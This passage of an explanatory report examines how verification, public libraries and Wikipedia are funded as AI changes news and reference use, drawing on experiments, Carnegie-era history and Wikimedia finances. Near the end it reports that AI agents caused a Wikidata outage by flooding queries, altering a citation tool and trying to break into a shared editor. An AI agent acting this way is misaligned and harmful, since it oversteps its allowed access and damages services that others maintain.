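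*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling stories about their scandals misinformation. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, these false claims won more support than apologising or staying silent. They worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and they did not lower general trust in the media. In one experiment, a fact-check eliminated the gain. Schiff and colleagues had reported the video result by 2023, two years before OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2, so politicians may now find it easier to dismiss real video as fake.

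People may also disbelieve a politician who dismisses a real recording as fake. In July 2023 a Sudanese politician, Mubarak Ardol, said that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, although it was authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked replies on X and found that 91 per cent distrusted the denial and 2 per cent accepted it. Many thought the recording's overlapping voices and insider jokes were too intricate for AI, and others said that they had never trusted him. Another recording, which fact-checkers found to be AI-generated, met almost as much distrust, but only about a tenth of the reasons people gave concerned AI, and far more concerned the person who had posted it. Mohamed concludes that people mostly judged by their loyalties, though the most-liked replies to a politician are a poor sample of public opinion.

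The liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real recordings as fake, makes verification more valuable without giving anyone a new reason to pay for it. An archived copy with a reliable date can show that a recording existed before the dispute and has not changed since, though it can't show that the original was genuine. The whole electorate benefits when a false denial is exposed, but a single newsroom or archive pays for the work. *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, Şimşek's background paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy, makes the general point that AI makes persuasive falsehoods cheaper to produce and authenticity harder to check, which leaves verification "systematically underprovided".

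### Why a trusted source may gain

If readers know one source they trust, more fakes elsewhere may send them to it. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) models each news outlet as a signal about the truth that contains some error. AI exposes every outlet to the same additional error, Δ, but an outlet that can check its pictures and sources absorbs only a fraction of it, αΔ. Suppose a newspaper starts with an error of 2 and a social media feed with an error of 5, and AI adds 4. The feed's error rises to 9. If α is a quarter, the newspaper's rises only to 3, so the gap between them grows from 3 to 6. Readers may therefore trust the newspaper a little less but want it more.

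Campante and colleagues tested this with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. In February and March 2025 the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and 1 per cent of website visitors by pop-up, to take a short picture quiz, and 17,199 people took part. A random half saw three pairs of images and had to say which ones AI had generated. The other half had to say in which countries similar, genuine photographs had been taken. People got 28 per cent of the answers right in the AI quiz, hardly better than guessing among the four options, and 88 per cent in the other.

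The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations, a moderate shift. Trust in the media, including the *Süddeutsche* itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations in the working paper and by about half that in the results Campante and colleagues presented in July 2026. Trust in the newspaper fell by only about 0.02 points, from an average of 2.9 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

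The team could track how about 6,000 participants used the site. Those who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages about 2.5 per cent more often over the next three days, but the difference faded and was not statistically significant after the fifth day. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, roughly 4 per cent of the comparison group had cancelled, compared with just under 3 per cent of the AI quiz group. Campante and colleagues value the better retention at €456,000 a year, or about €1.60 for each of the newspaper's 285,000 online subscribers in 2024.

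The result applies to a narrow group. Of the participants, 94 per cent already subscribed, and the extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers did not change their habits. The quiz did not change how much participants said they would pay for news. The experiment therefore shows that fear of fakes can keep subscribers loyal, which is easier than winning new ones. It also tested the effect of making people notice fakes rather than the effect of more fakes, since both groups were living with the same number. In a February 2026 survey of a different sample, the two quiz groups no longer differed in concern or trust.

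In the essay *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever*, Wihbey (2025) doubts that audiences in general will look for trustworthy sources, arguing that many people online no longer care whether content is authentic and that some distrust the institutions that could tell them. The essay offers little data, but it gives a fair reason not to generalise from subscribers to a serious newspaper, whose average concern about misinformation was already near the top of the scale.

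### What a subscription pays for

A newspaper subscription is a club good, but loyal subscribers can also pay for discoveries that everyone uses. When the *Süddeutsche* broke the Panama Papers, the 2016 investigation into offshore companies, people who had never bought the paper learned what it had found because other outlets could repeat the facts.

Subscribers are less likely to pay for checking what only other people see. A false video that spreads among teenagers on TikTok may never reach the newspaper's subscribers, and a correction behind a paywall won't reach the teenagers. The newspaper benefits commercially from being a reliable place to go, and the quiz raised its income because the rest of the web looked worse. If other careful publishers also move behind paywalls, the average quality of what remains open falls, as it did when the thorough health guides were withdrawn.

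Institutions that give everything away have no subscribers to retain. Readers worried about fakes might visit Wikipedia or a fact-checking site more often, but that brings in money only if more people donate, which the *Süddeutsche* experiment did not test. A free archive might even lose money if heavier traffic raises its costs more than its donations.

### AI as a cheap checker

AI also reduces the cost of checking. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues had a model split long answers into single claims and use web searches to judge whether each was supported. The model agreed with paid crowd workers on 72 per cent of about 16,000 claims. The researchers looked closely at 100 disagreements and sided with the model in 76. The automated check cost 19 cents per answer of about 32 claims, compared with $4 for the crowd workers. Models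 have improved greatly since then.

People check claims slowly. The annotators in the study by Dolezal and colleagues took an average of 41 minutes to check the claims from five pages, or at least a minute and a half per claim. But the 16,000 claims came from short biographies, and a web search can settle most of those. A search does little for a rumour that is an hour old, because nobody has yet phoned the hospital or the ministry. The automated checker relies on pages that others publish, so its accuracy depends on institutions that are already losing visits to AI answers.

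People may trust a cheap AI checker more than they should. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomised experiment with a large sample representative of the American population, found that people trusted AI answers more when they came with links and citations, even when these were wrong or invented. Participants who trusted the answers more also spent less time evaluating them. Showing sources therefore makes a checker safer only if someone sometimes opens them.

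Some technologists want to build a "full epistemic stack", a shared set of tools and data formats for tracing where claims come from. The lowest layer would record observations and who made them. Above it, one set of records would link each claim to its evidence, and another would link it to objections and replies. At the top, readers and their AI assistants would decide which sources to believe. Language models would do most of the clerical work, and anyone could reuse checks that others had already run. Its advocates expect that the hardest part will be getting people to use it.

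Cheaper checking changes the funding problem described in the first section. If checking a claim costs 12 cents and is worth 5 cents to each reader, at least three readers must share the cost, and each would rather let the others pay. If it costs half a cent, a single reader gains by paying for it alone, so nobody needs to organise a collection. The stack's shared records would still be a public good, because each contributor pays to add a link that benefits everyone. So would the original evidence, which somebody has to gather and preserve before any machine can search it.

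The lemons argument best fits little-known websites, where AI text is most common and visitors have no reputation to go by. An unknown author of a careful health page is in much the same position as the thorough writers in the example. Well-known institutions are in less danger because readers can recognise them, and synthetic media probably makes their work more valuable. Publishers that charge readers can most easily turn that extra value into income, so a free library, encyclopedia or archive needs other funding to meet the additional demand.

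## Public libraries: local taxes and conditional grants

Local taxes became a lasting source of income for public libraries more than a century before the web. Most earlier libraries were clubs. In colonial American towns, people pooled their money to buy books and generally lent them only to those who had paid (Copp, *Carnegie Libraries*, US National Park Service). The fees kept out many working-class families.

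In 1790, residents of Franklin, Massachusetts, voted to lend one another, free of charge, the books that Benjamin Franklin had given the town. But a gift of books brings no income to replace them when they wear out. In 1833 a town meeting in Peterborough, New Hampshire, approved tax money for a library, and the town claims to have been the first to do so, according to LHRT News' *Libraries and Librarians* (2026), a draft history of American public libraries. Massachusetts allowed Boston to tax for a library in 1848. Four years later the banker Joshua Bates offered the city $50,000 for books if it would provide a building free to everyone.

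Britain's Public Libraries Act of 1850 let boroughs of at least 10,000 people levy up to a halfpenny in the pound on the rental value of property, if two thirds of the ratepayers who voted agreed. The money could pay for a building and a librarian but not for books, which Parliament expected donors to supply. In 1855 Parliament raised the limit to a penny and let councils buy books, but the new limit stayed until 1919 and left many small towns with too little money to run a good library. Permission to tax did not produce many libraries in the United States either, which had only about 649 public libraries in 1887.

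### Carnegie's formula

The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie changed this with a standard offer. He and his foundation gave about $56 million for 2,509 libraries, 1,681 of them in the United States, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Andrew Carnegie's Library Legacy* (2025). The American buildings cost a little over $40 million, or about $24,000 each.

A town applied by writing to Carnegie's secretary, James Bertram, who sent back a form. Bertram wanted to know the population, the income of any existing library, the tax rate the town would pledge, the highest rate the law allowed and how much that rate would have raised over the past five years. He could then judge whether the promised tax would produce the money. He set the size of the grant mainly by population.

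The town had to own a site with room for expansion. Its council also had to pass a resolution accepting the gift and ordering a property tax that would raise a tenth of the gift every year. Carnegie then paid for the building. From 1908 Bertram also vetted the plans, because he thought too many towns were spending the money on grand fronts and wasted space.

Medford, a logging town in Wisconsin, already spent $600 a year on its library. In 1913 it agreed to keep doing so, and Carnegie's foundation gave $6,000 for a building. Within ten years the town had spent as much as the foundation. If money earns 5 per cent a year, a permanent payment of $600 a year is worth $12,000 at the start (600 ÷ 0.05), so the town was taking on two thirds of the total cost.

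### Why the gift needed the tax

Carnegie could have paid the running costs himself by adding an endowment, invested money whose returns cover expenses. He did this in Braddock, the home of one of his steel plants. Endowing Medford's library would have taken another $12,000, and at that rate the same fortune would have reached only a third as many towns. A building with no income would have cost less, but nobody would have paid for its coal, librarian or new books.

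A library tax without a gift often failed for a different reason. Suppose a town has a thousand taxpayers who split every bill equally. A library costs $600 a year to run, and interest on the $6,000 building adds $300, so each taxpayer owes 90 cents a year. Four hundred of them value the library at $2 a year and the other six hundred at 75 cents, for a total of $1,250. The library is worth more than it costs, but the six hundred would vote against it because they would owe more than they think it is worth. If a donor pays for the building, which is a third of the annual cost, the tax falls to 60 cents, everyone gains and the vote passes.

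The pledge also protected the donor from crowding out, since a council that already supported a library, as Medford's did, might otherwise have taken a free building as a reason to spend less of its own money. And it meant supporters did not have to win the money again every year. Once the council had ordered an annual tax, opponents had to persuade it to break a written promise.

Sometimes the offer changed the law as well. Carnegie first offered Pittsburgh $250,000 in 1881, and the city declined because it believed it could not spend taxes on a library. In 1886 officials decided they could, and Carnegie raised the offer to $1 million for a central library and four branches.

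This arrangement depends on users living where the tax is collected. Medford's taxpayers could walk to their library, and few outsiders used it. A web archive or online encyclopedia serves people everywhere, so a town that taxed itself to fund one would be paying mostly for people who live elsewhere.

### Refusals and broken pledges

About 225 American communities turned down a Carnegie library grant, according to Carnegie Libraries in Iowa's *Declined Carnegie Grants*. Since 1,412 communities accepted, roughly one offer in seven was declined. In West Virginia only four of eight approved grants went ahead, and most of the towns that refused could not raise a tenth of the grant each year in taxes, according to e-WV, the state's online encyclopedia. In Connellsville, Pennsylvania, opponents of the new tax complained to Carnegie in 1900 that the town could not afford it. His office replied,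 in effect, that the elected council had the power to decide. Elsewhere people objected to Carnegie himself, especially after the violent 1892 strike at his Homestead steel plant.

Carnegie thought that a community unwilling to maintain a library "had better not possess it". Making his grants conditional on local upkeep favoured places with property to tax and a habit of taxing it, and a poor town could fail to qualify even if it needed a library more than its neighbours did. By 1920 Indiana had 164 Carnegie libraries, or 56 for every million residents, while Virginia had three, or 1.3 per million.

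A town that accepted a Carnegie grant could also stop paying for its library, and Carnegie had no practical way to take the building back. Rutherford College, a small town in North Carolina, received $2,500 for a library, but by 1926 the building was rarely open. The town's former librarian, Anna Rutherford, wrote that the council had spent most of the library's taxes on roads, and asked whether the building could become a community centre. LHRT News' *The Women of Rutherford College, North Carolina* (2026) quotes Bertram's reply that the community "never kept its pledge". He refused to approve the change because he did not want to set a precedent for thousands of other towns. Refusing was about the only penalty he could impose, and Rutherford College has no library today.

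Even a pledge that a town kept could be too small. The economist Alvin Johnson visited about a hundred Carnegie libraries for the foundation and concluded that many gave poor service because they lacked trained librarians. Pledges were also fixed in dollars, and American prices roughly doubled between 1913 and 1920, so the same payment bought about half as much by 1920.

### What libraries return

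Berkes and Nencka (2019), in *'Novel' Ideas*, compared towns that built Carnegie libraries with towns that received preliminary approval but then rejected the money. Patenting followed the same trend in both groups until the libraries opened, then rose in the library towns relative to the others. A later version, *Knowledge Access*, puts the gain at 7 to 11 per cent over the twenty years after construction. The published article puts it at 10 to 12 per cent, according to *Public Libraries*, a summary by EveryLibrary, which campaigns for library funding. Berkes and Nencka suggest that the gain came from readers' access to scientific knowledge and to one another.

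The matching earlier trends make it unlikely that inventive towns wanted libraries more. They don't rule out a shock when a town made its decision, though. A town that refused a grant because its main employer had just closed would probably have patented less anyway.

Modern libraries are harder to study because their budgets barely change from year to year. Gilpin, Karger and Nencka (2023), in *The Returns to Public Library Investment*, looked at building projects, which cause sudden jumps in spending. They identified school districts where nearby libraries had spent at least $200 per pupil in grades three to eight on construction or renovation in a single year between 2010 and 2017. Since these pupils are about a tenth of the population, that is roughly $20 per resident. They compared these districts with others that had no such project or had not had one yet.

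Library visits dipped during the building year and then rose by 8 to 10 per cent, and the gain lasted for the seven years of the study. Children's borrowing and attendance at events rose by 5 to 15 per cent. Reading scores in nearby schools rose by about 0.01 standard deviations at first and by 0.02 to 0.04 later. A gain of 0.04 would move a pupil from the middle of the national ranking to about the 52nd percentile. Gilpin and colleagues estimate that this small gain is larger per dollar than the gain from spending on schools, but they warn that the two kinds of project differ too much in size for a precise comparison. Mathematics results were mixed.

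Two further tests support the reading result. Projects 30 to 50 miles away had no effect on scores, and neither did projects costing less than $30 per pupil. If the districts that invested had been improving anyway, the distant libraries would probably have shown some effect too. After building, the libraries also hired more staff and their running costs rose by 2 to 5 per cent, so the gain did not come from the new buildings alone.

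Other studies that Gilpin and colleagues review found mixed results. One found that children who grew up with a Carnegie library went further in school and earned more, while another found that library investment in the same era did not affect political participation. In Bogotá, two new libraries did not raise the test scores of nearby high school students.

### Who pays today

American public libraries spent about $12 billion on operations in 2018, or some $37 for each resident. Local government has become more important since the early 1990s:

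| Source of library income | 1992 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Local government | 79% | 86% |
| State government | 12% | 7% |
| Federal government | 1% | 0.3% |
| Other, including donations | about 8% | about 7% |

Most of the local money comes from property taxes, so voters often decide on it directly. *The November 2026 Stacks* (Huizenga, 2026) reports that voters approved 41 of the 60 local library funding measures that EveryLibrary tracked in 22 states in November 2026. In Saline County, Arkansas, campaigners who had failed to get books removed tried to cut the library's budget instead, and lost. Voters in Wyoming, Oklahoma and Utah rejected tax caps that could have reduced funding for libraries and other public services.

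Nineteen of the 60 measures failed, so local funding is not secure for any one library. But it is robust for the system as a whole, because an opponent would have to win in thousands of separate places. The drawback is that a child's library depends on the value of the houses around it, as it did under Carnegie's rule.

### The federal library agency

The federal share is small but concentrated. The Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS) sends most of its library money to state library agencies, which use it for services that small towns could not buy alone. Its grants make up about 30 per cent of the Kansas State Library's budget, according to *Kansas librarians tell their story* (Nomer, 2026).

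On 14 March 2025 President Trump ordered the IMLS and other agencies to shrink to the minimum the law requires. The administration appointed an acting director, put 85 per cent of the staff on paid leave, dissolved the board and cut back grants, as Publishers Weekly's *Trump Administration Withdraws Appeal to 2025 IMLS Decision* recounts. Within weeks, Mississippi's state library agency suspended Hoopla, which lends e-books and audiobooks.

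The attorneys general of 21 states sued in Rhode Island over the dismantling of the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS), and the American Library Association (ALA) and a public employees' union sued in Washington. On 21 November 2025 the Rhode Island judge ruled the dismantling illegal and unconstitutional and permanently barred it, according to School Library Journal's *A Victory for IMLS as Court Blocks Trump's Attempt to Dismantle Agency*. The agency restored all its cancelled grants on 3 December.

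In April 2026 the administration dropped its appeal and settled with the ALA and the union. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Settles Challenge to Library Agency Cuts* (2026) reports that it agreed not to cut staff and to continue legally required research. Days before the settlement, however, the administration had proposed a budget with no money for the agency in fiscal 2027, and in October it was still trying to cut funding to nearly zero. The IMLS nevertheless invited applications for 2027 grants, due by 13 November.

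The courts stopped the president from closing an agency that Congress had created, but they can't make Congress fund it. Congress decides on that funding every year, whereas a Carnegie town's council settled its library's funding with one resolution.

### E-books and the library as tenant

Libraries have become more dependent on annual money because they lend e-books, whose licences often expire. Under the first-sale doctrine, a library in the United States that buys a printed book owns that copy and may lend, sell or give it away without asking the publisher. Lending an e-book means copying a file, which requires the publisher's permission, so the publisher sets the terms in a licence. In 2011 HarperCollins began ending each licence after 26 loans, and other large publishers commonly sell licences that expire after two years.

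If a hardback costs $20 and survives ten years of lending, while a two-year e-book licence costs $60, the library would need five licences, or $300, to offer the e-book for the same ten years. The licence usually allows only one reader at a time, so the library has to keep a waiting list even though many people could technically read the file at once.

Expiring licences also make one-off funding less useful. Printed books bought with a donation or a building bond stay on the shelves when the budget is cut. If the council cuts the budget for licences, e-books disappear as their terms run out, and the library has no copy to preserve or to check a later edition against. Libraries can't easily replace them by scanning the printed books they own and lending the scans, because publishers won a lawsuit against the Internet Archive for doing so.

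In 2021 Maryland passed a law requiring publishers to license e-books to libraries on reasonable terms. A federal judge blocked it the next year, ruling that federal copyright law overrides it. Albanese (2026) reports in *The Queue* that library advocates were still debating in November 2026 whether state laws could fix the market. States could instead regulate the contracts their own libraries sign, which they control as buyers, but a small state that refused bad terms might get fewer books.

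## Wikipedia: donated money and donated work

For most of its history, Wikipedia has depended mainly on donations to the Wikimedia Foundation and on volunteers' time, because no town has much reason to tax itself for an encyclopedia that people all over the world read.

The time people donate to Wikipedia is probably worth more than the money. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for the year to June 2025, about 265,000 people volunteered. If each gave an hour a week, valued at $25, their work would be worth about $345 million a year, far more than the foundation spends. The hour a week is a guess, and a small core of editors does much more than the rest, but the foundation could not afford to replace them at market wages.

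### How readers become donors and editors

Donations of both money and work usually start with a visit to Wikipedia. Readers see a banner asking for money, and a few give. Some notice a mistake and correct it, and a few of them keep editing for years. Their work improves the articles, which brings more readers. In *Wikipedia at 25* (2026), Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, writes that volunteers keep going partly because they can see that people read their work.

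An AI answer can break this loop even when it relies on Wikipedia. Someone who learns from a chatbot when a bridge opened sees no donation banner, can't correct the date and isn't included in the page counts that volunteers look at. Henner cites research that found a click-through rate of 0.33 per cent from AI chatbots and 8.6 per cent from Google Search. Henner thinks Wikipedia's content probably reaches more people than ever, but through companies that send back neither donors nor editors.

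### Income, spending and savings

So far the money has held up. The foundation's income grew about two and a half times between 2016 and 2025, and then levelled off:

| Year to June | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $81.9 million | $65.9 million |
| 2020 | $129.2 million | $112.5 million |
| 2023 | $180.2 million | $169.1 million |
| 2024 | $185.4 million | $178.5 million |
| 2025 | $208 million | $191 million |
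| 2026 | $207.5 million | $208.5 million |

In the year to June 2026 the foundation spent more than it took in for the first time, though only by about $1 million. This was mainly because spending rose, while income hardly changed. One year of flat income is weak evidence of trouble. Income fell in 2021–22, when the foundation lost $11.7 million on its investments, and recovered the next year.

Gifts made up 91 per cent of income in the year to June 2025. They rose by about 7.5 per cent that year, the first full financial year after AI Overviews appeared. Most of the rest came from investments and from Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid data service for large companies that brought in 4 per cent of the total.

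Pay made up 57 per cent of the foundation's spending that year. Broken down by purpose, the spending included $85.8 million on technology and $60.4 million on what the foundation calls support for volunteers, which includes $29 million of grants. Fundraising cost $21.8 million, or about 12 cents for each dollar donated.

At the end of June 2025 the foundation had net assets of $296.6 million ($310.8 million in assets less $14.2 million in debts), which would be enough to cover about 17 months of spending at the 2026 rate. The Wikimedia Endowment holds a further $169.4 million. It has been a separate charity since September 2023, according to *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025).

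An endowment is meant to last, so its managers usually spend only part of the return. If Wikipedia's endowment paid out 4 per cent a year, it would provide about $6.8 million, or 3 per cent of what the foundation spends. To pay for everything, it would have to be about thirty times as large. Wikipedia's savings could therefore cover shortfalls in some bad years, but they can't replace donations.

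### Why income can grow while visits fall

Henner reports that page views across the foundation's projects fell from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025. Income per thousand page views rose from about 42 cents to about $1.18, and inflation explains only a small part of the increase. The foundation has evidently become much better at raising money from its visitors. It also emails past donors, who can give again without opening an article.

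Past donors who give again delay the effect of lost visits on donations. Suppose a charity has 1,000 donors. Each year 80 per cent of them give again, and banners bring in 200 new ones. If visits fall by a tenth and stay there, banners bring in only 180 new donors a year. The charity has 980 donors after one year, a fall of only 2 per cent, and about 933 after five years, before settling at 900. The foundation's good results up to 2025 therefore don't show that its income can withstand a loss of visits to AI answers.

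### Members in Germany

Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that supports Wikipedia, collects dues as well as donations. It has more than 100,000 members, most of whom pay dues but have no vote. Dues should hold up better than donations when people visit Wikipedia less, because members keep paying until they cancel instead of deciding each year whether to give. But the association still needs a way to reach new members, and the obvious one, a banner on Wikipedia, depends on those visits.

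Membership doesn't seem cheaper to run. The association and its fundraising company spent €6.8 million on publicity, advertising and administration in 2025, or 22.6 per cent of their total spending. The American foundation spent about 23 per cent on fundraising and administration, according to its 2024–25 tax return, although the two organisations may classify their costs differently.

The Wikimedia Foundation once planned to have members. Its board dropped the idea in 2006 because the foundation could not meet the registration requirements in Florida, where it was then based. A membership association in one country can rely on a shared language, banking system and tax law, but a charity with donors all over the world cannot. Dues would not solve the free-rider problem either, because people could still use Wikipedia without paying them.

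### What makes readers give

Fundraisers often tell people how many others have given, hoping they will join in. The economists Maximilian Linek and Christian Traxler tested this in *Framing and social information nudges at Wikipedia* (2021) by showing different donation banners to randomly chosen German users. Changing the information about how many others were giving had no detectable effect, but presenting the same number of donors as disappointingly low raised the share of people who gave.

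Their survey experiment suggests a reason. The negative wording made people think that others were giving less, while changing the number itself did not shift their average belief. People apparently gave more when they thought others were giving less, as donors would if they cared about the total raised and not only about the warm glow of giving. The trials measured donations but not whether readers later trusted the appeals less.

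Fundraisers will be tempted to exaggerate their need if appeals to need bring in donations. In November 2022, volunteers on English Wikipedia rejected the Wikimedia Foundation's proposed banners, partly because the wording made the site sound close to financial trouble, and the foundation rewrote them. The dispute resumed in December 2026, when British readers saw an appeal that cited rising hardware costs. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026), critics on social media asked why a foundation with such large reserves needed more money. The foundation replied that it needed continuing support to pay for infrastructure, security and automated traffic.

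The $328 million probably includes more than spare cash. It is close to the foundation's total assets of a year earlier, which include equipment and money that donors gave for particular purposes. It also seems to leave out the endowment. The foundation and the endowment together had about $466 million in net assets at the end of June 2025, so the critics could have quoted a larger number.

The Wikimedia Foundation spent $3.1 million on internet hosting in 2022–23, less than 2 per cent of its total spending (Wikimedia Foundation, 2023). The endowment's returns alone could pay twice that. The hosting figure understates the cost of keeping the site online because it excludes new servers and the engineers who keep them running. But most of the money goes on salaries, so an appeal that stresses hardware gives readers a poor idea of how their donations are spent.

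A better question is whether the foundation should spend as much as it does. Its wage bill rose from about $7 million in 2010–11 to $109 million in 2024–25. In 2017 an opinion piece in the volunteers' newspaper compared the growth in spending to cancer, and proposed a spending cap and an endowment whose capital the foundation could not spend. The average spending is easy to defend, at about a tenth of a cent per page view. But the Samuelson condition concerns the last few million dollars, and the average doesn't show whether readers gained anything from those.

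The foundation's case for large savings is stronger now than it was in 2017. If its income fell by 10 per cent a year while spending stayed at $208.5 million, its net assets of $296.6 million would cover the shortfall for a little over five years, assuming it could use all of them. That would give it time to find other funders or to shrink in an orderly way. The appeal might have persuaded British readers more easily if it had explained this.

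### Fewer people, more machines

Wikipedia's readers are hard to count because some bots are built to pass as people. In the spring of 2025 its traffic seemed to surge, mostly from Brazil. The Wikimedia Foundation then improved its bot detection and found that much of the surge came from such bots. In October 2025 it reported that, with these bots excluded, human page views over the previous few months had been about 8 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024. It attributed the decline to AI answers and to people looking for information on social media.

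Henner thinks AI has sped up the decline but doubts that it is the main cause, and points to a generation that scrolls through short videos and fragments of text instead of searching and reading articles. The timing supports this, since new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, and ChatGPT did not exist for most of that period. Phones may also matter, because their share of Wikipedia's traffic rose from 62 to 74 per cent over the same years and few people want to write encyclopedia articles on a phone.

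The page views fit Henner's explanation less well. They fell by 9 per cent over nine years, while the foundation's comparison shows a fall of about 8 per cent in a single year. If both figures are right, most of the loss is recent, as one would expect if AI were responsible. This is only suggestive, because the figures cover different periods and may treat bots differently. Similarweb, a web traffic company, estimates that visits fell by 23 per cent between 2022 and 2025. The comparison of language editions described earlier also found that AI Overviews reduced search visits to English Wikipedia by about 5 per cent in 2024. A slow change in habits could explain most of the fall in new editors, and AI could explain much of the recent fall in readers.

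Internet use grew by 83 per cent between 2016 and 2025. Henner's most dramatic figure is that Wikimedia would now have 355 billion page views a year, twice the real number, if it had kept pace. This figure needs more caution because it assumes that the 2.7 billion newcomers would read as much as earlier users did. Many of them speak languages in which Wikipedia offers little. The Hindi edition has about 160,000 articles for 600 million speakers, and the Swahili edition has 80,000 for 100 million. Much of the gap therefore consists of readers Wikipedia never had, not readers it lost to AI or short videos.

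Some of the lost visits had a technical cause. Oltrepier and colleagues report that Google, apparently in May 2024, changed how it indexed Wikipedia, which sent people arriving on phones through an extra redirect and slowed their pages. The foundation took more than a year to notice and fix the problem. The redirect also led Google to drop 20 million pages of Wikimedia Commons, the foundation's library of images and other media, from its results. After engineers removed the redirect for Google's crawler in June 2025, visits from Google rose for eleven weeks and doubled.

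AI Overviews arrived in the same month, so a simple before-and-after count of visits would overstate AI's effect by including some of the loss caused by the redirect. Comparing language editions avoids this problem if the redirect slowed all of them about equally.

Fewer people are visiting Wikipedia, while crawler traffic is growing. Crawlers account for most of the site's most expensive traffic, as the first section described. But if they doubled the 2022–23 hosting bill, the extra $3 million or so would be about 1.5 per cent of current spending. Engineers' time probably costs more, because they have to identify each new crawler, slow it down and repair whatever it broke. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that the foundation now throttles some scrapers and charges companies such as Google and Meta for heavy use.

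AI agents, which act on websites as well as copying them, can do worse damage. In October 2026 the foundation blamed OpenAI's agents for a major outage of Wikidata, its free database of facts, in May. It said the agents had sent thousands of queries, altered its citation tool and tried to break into a shared text editor. OpenAI said it would help to investigate. Agents like these add to the foundation's costs with no prospect of a donation or an edit in return, while human readers cost almost nothing to serve and may one day contribute.

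### Whether volunteers stay when readers leave

In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia in mainland China. Editors in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still use it, but they had lost a large part of their audience and many of their fellow editors. In this natural experiment, the remaining editors contributed less. The classic theory of public goods suggests that volunteers should instead work harder when others leave, because fewer people remain to do the job.

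*Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (2011), by the economists Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu, found that these remaining editors cut their contributions by 42.8 per cent on average. Those who seemed to care most about the social side of the work cut back most, which suggests that people write partly for the company and the audience. This is a kind of warm glow that depends on how many others take part.

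AI answers would probably have a smaller effect than the Chinese block, which was sudden and removed collaborators along with readers. Editors may have less to respond to when nobody discusses, corrects or extends their additions. Most people who now ask a chatbot instead of opening an article never edited anything, and the regular editors are still there to respond to one another's work.

The editing figures are also less alarming than they look. Henner finds that edits per new user have more than doubled since 2016, and concludes that a shrinking group is doing more of the work. But the calculation divides all edits by new registrations, so the result can rise even if the number of active editors stays the same. Total edits grew by 37 per cent, and Henner agrees that the articles have improved. The danger will come later, when current editors retire, much as donors lapse, and too few new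 ones have joined to replace them.

Henner suggests showing editors how often other services reuse their work. That could restore some of their motivation at little cost, but only AI companies know how often their answers draw on a particular article.

Donated work can decline quickly, as it did on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs found that activity there fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That fall was relative to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then much less useful, and to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to it. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back alike, and votes on the remaining posts showed no clear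 change in quality, so the decline was not limited to easy or badly written questions.

Stack Overflow had been losing activity before ChatGPT, and many users blamed unfriendly moderation. The decline continued, and by late 2025 the site was receiving a few thousand new questions a month, down from about 200,000 at its peak.

Wikipedia is less exposed to this kind of loss. Programmers post questions because they need answers, and the public record is a by-product, so a chatbot that answers in private removes their reason to post. People who write about a medieval church usually know the subject already and want to share it, and a chatbot does not change that. The risk for Wikipedia is that they never see that the article is missing.

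### Can shared knowledge collapse?

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, develops a general theory of this by-product. In its model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. A gardener, for example, has to know how plants take up water and what the soil in the garden is like. People who put effort into learning gain knowledge of their own situation and, as an unpaid side effect, add a little to the general knowledge.

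AI advice about a particular case replaces some of the effort people put into learning. A gardener who gets a good watering schedule from an AI system stops experimenting, so others don't learn what those experiments would have shown. The shared stock of general knowledge then shrinks. Because that knowledge makes a person's own effort more productive, people have even less reason to learn, and the stock shrinks further.

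Whether the common stock collapses depends on how much less people contribute as it shrinks. Suppose the stock is 1,000 units, and each year 100 go out of date and people add 100. AI advice then cuts additions by a fifth, to 80, so the stock starts to shrink. If each 10 per cent fall in the stock reduces additions by only about 5 per cent, the decline stops at 640 units, where people add 64 units a year and 64 go out of date. If the same fall reduces additions by about 15 per cent, people add only 41 units a year when the stock reaches 640, while 64 go out of date, and the stock keeps falling towards zero. These numbers are invented and the paper's model is more complex, but it has the same two cases.

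Acemoglu and his co-authors find that collapse requires both sufficiently responsive effort and sufficiently accurate AI advice. Beyond some point, more accurate advice can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, even though each of them is right to follow it. In the model, a better system for pooling what people learn always helps and makes collapse less likely. An encyclopedia is one such system, and this is a reason to fund Wikipedia even if nobody visited the site directly.

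The model fits Stack Overflow better than Wikipedia, because most Wikipedia editors don't write to solve a problem of their own. China's block of Wikipedia shows that editors can respond strongly to losing their audience, but nobody seems to have measured how strongly they respond to a poorer stock of knowledge. The model also assumes that only human effort produces new general knowledge, although AI systems now prove new theorems.

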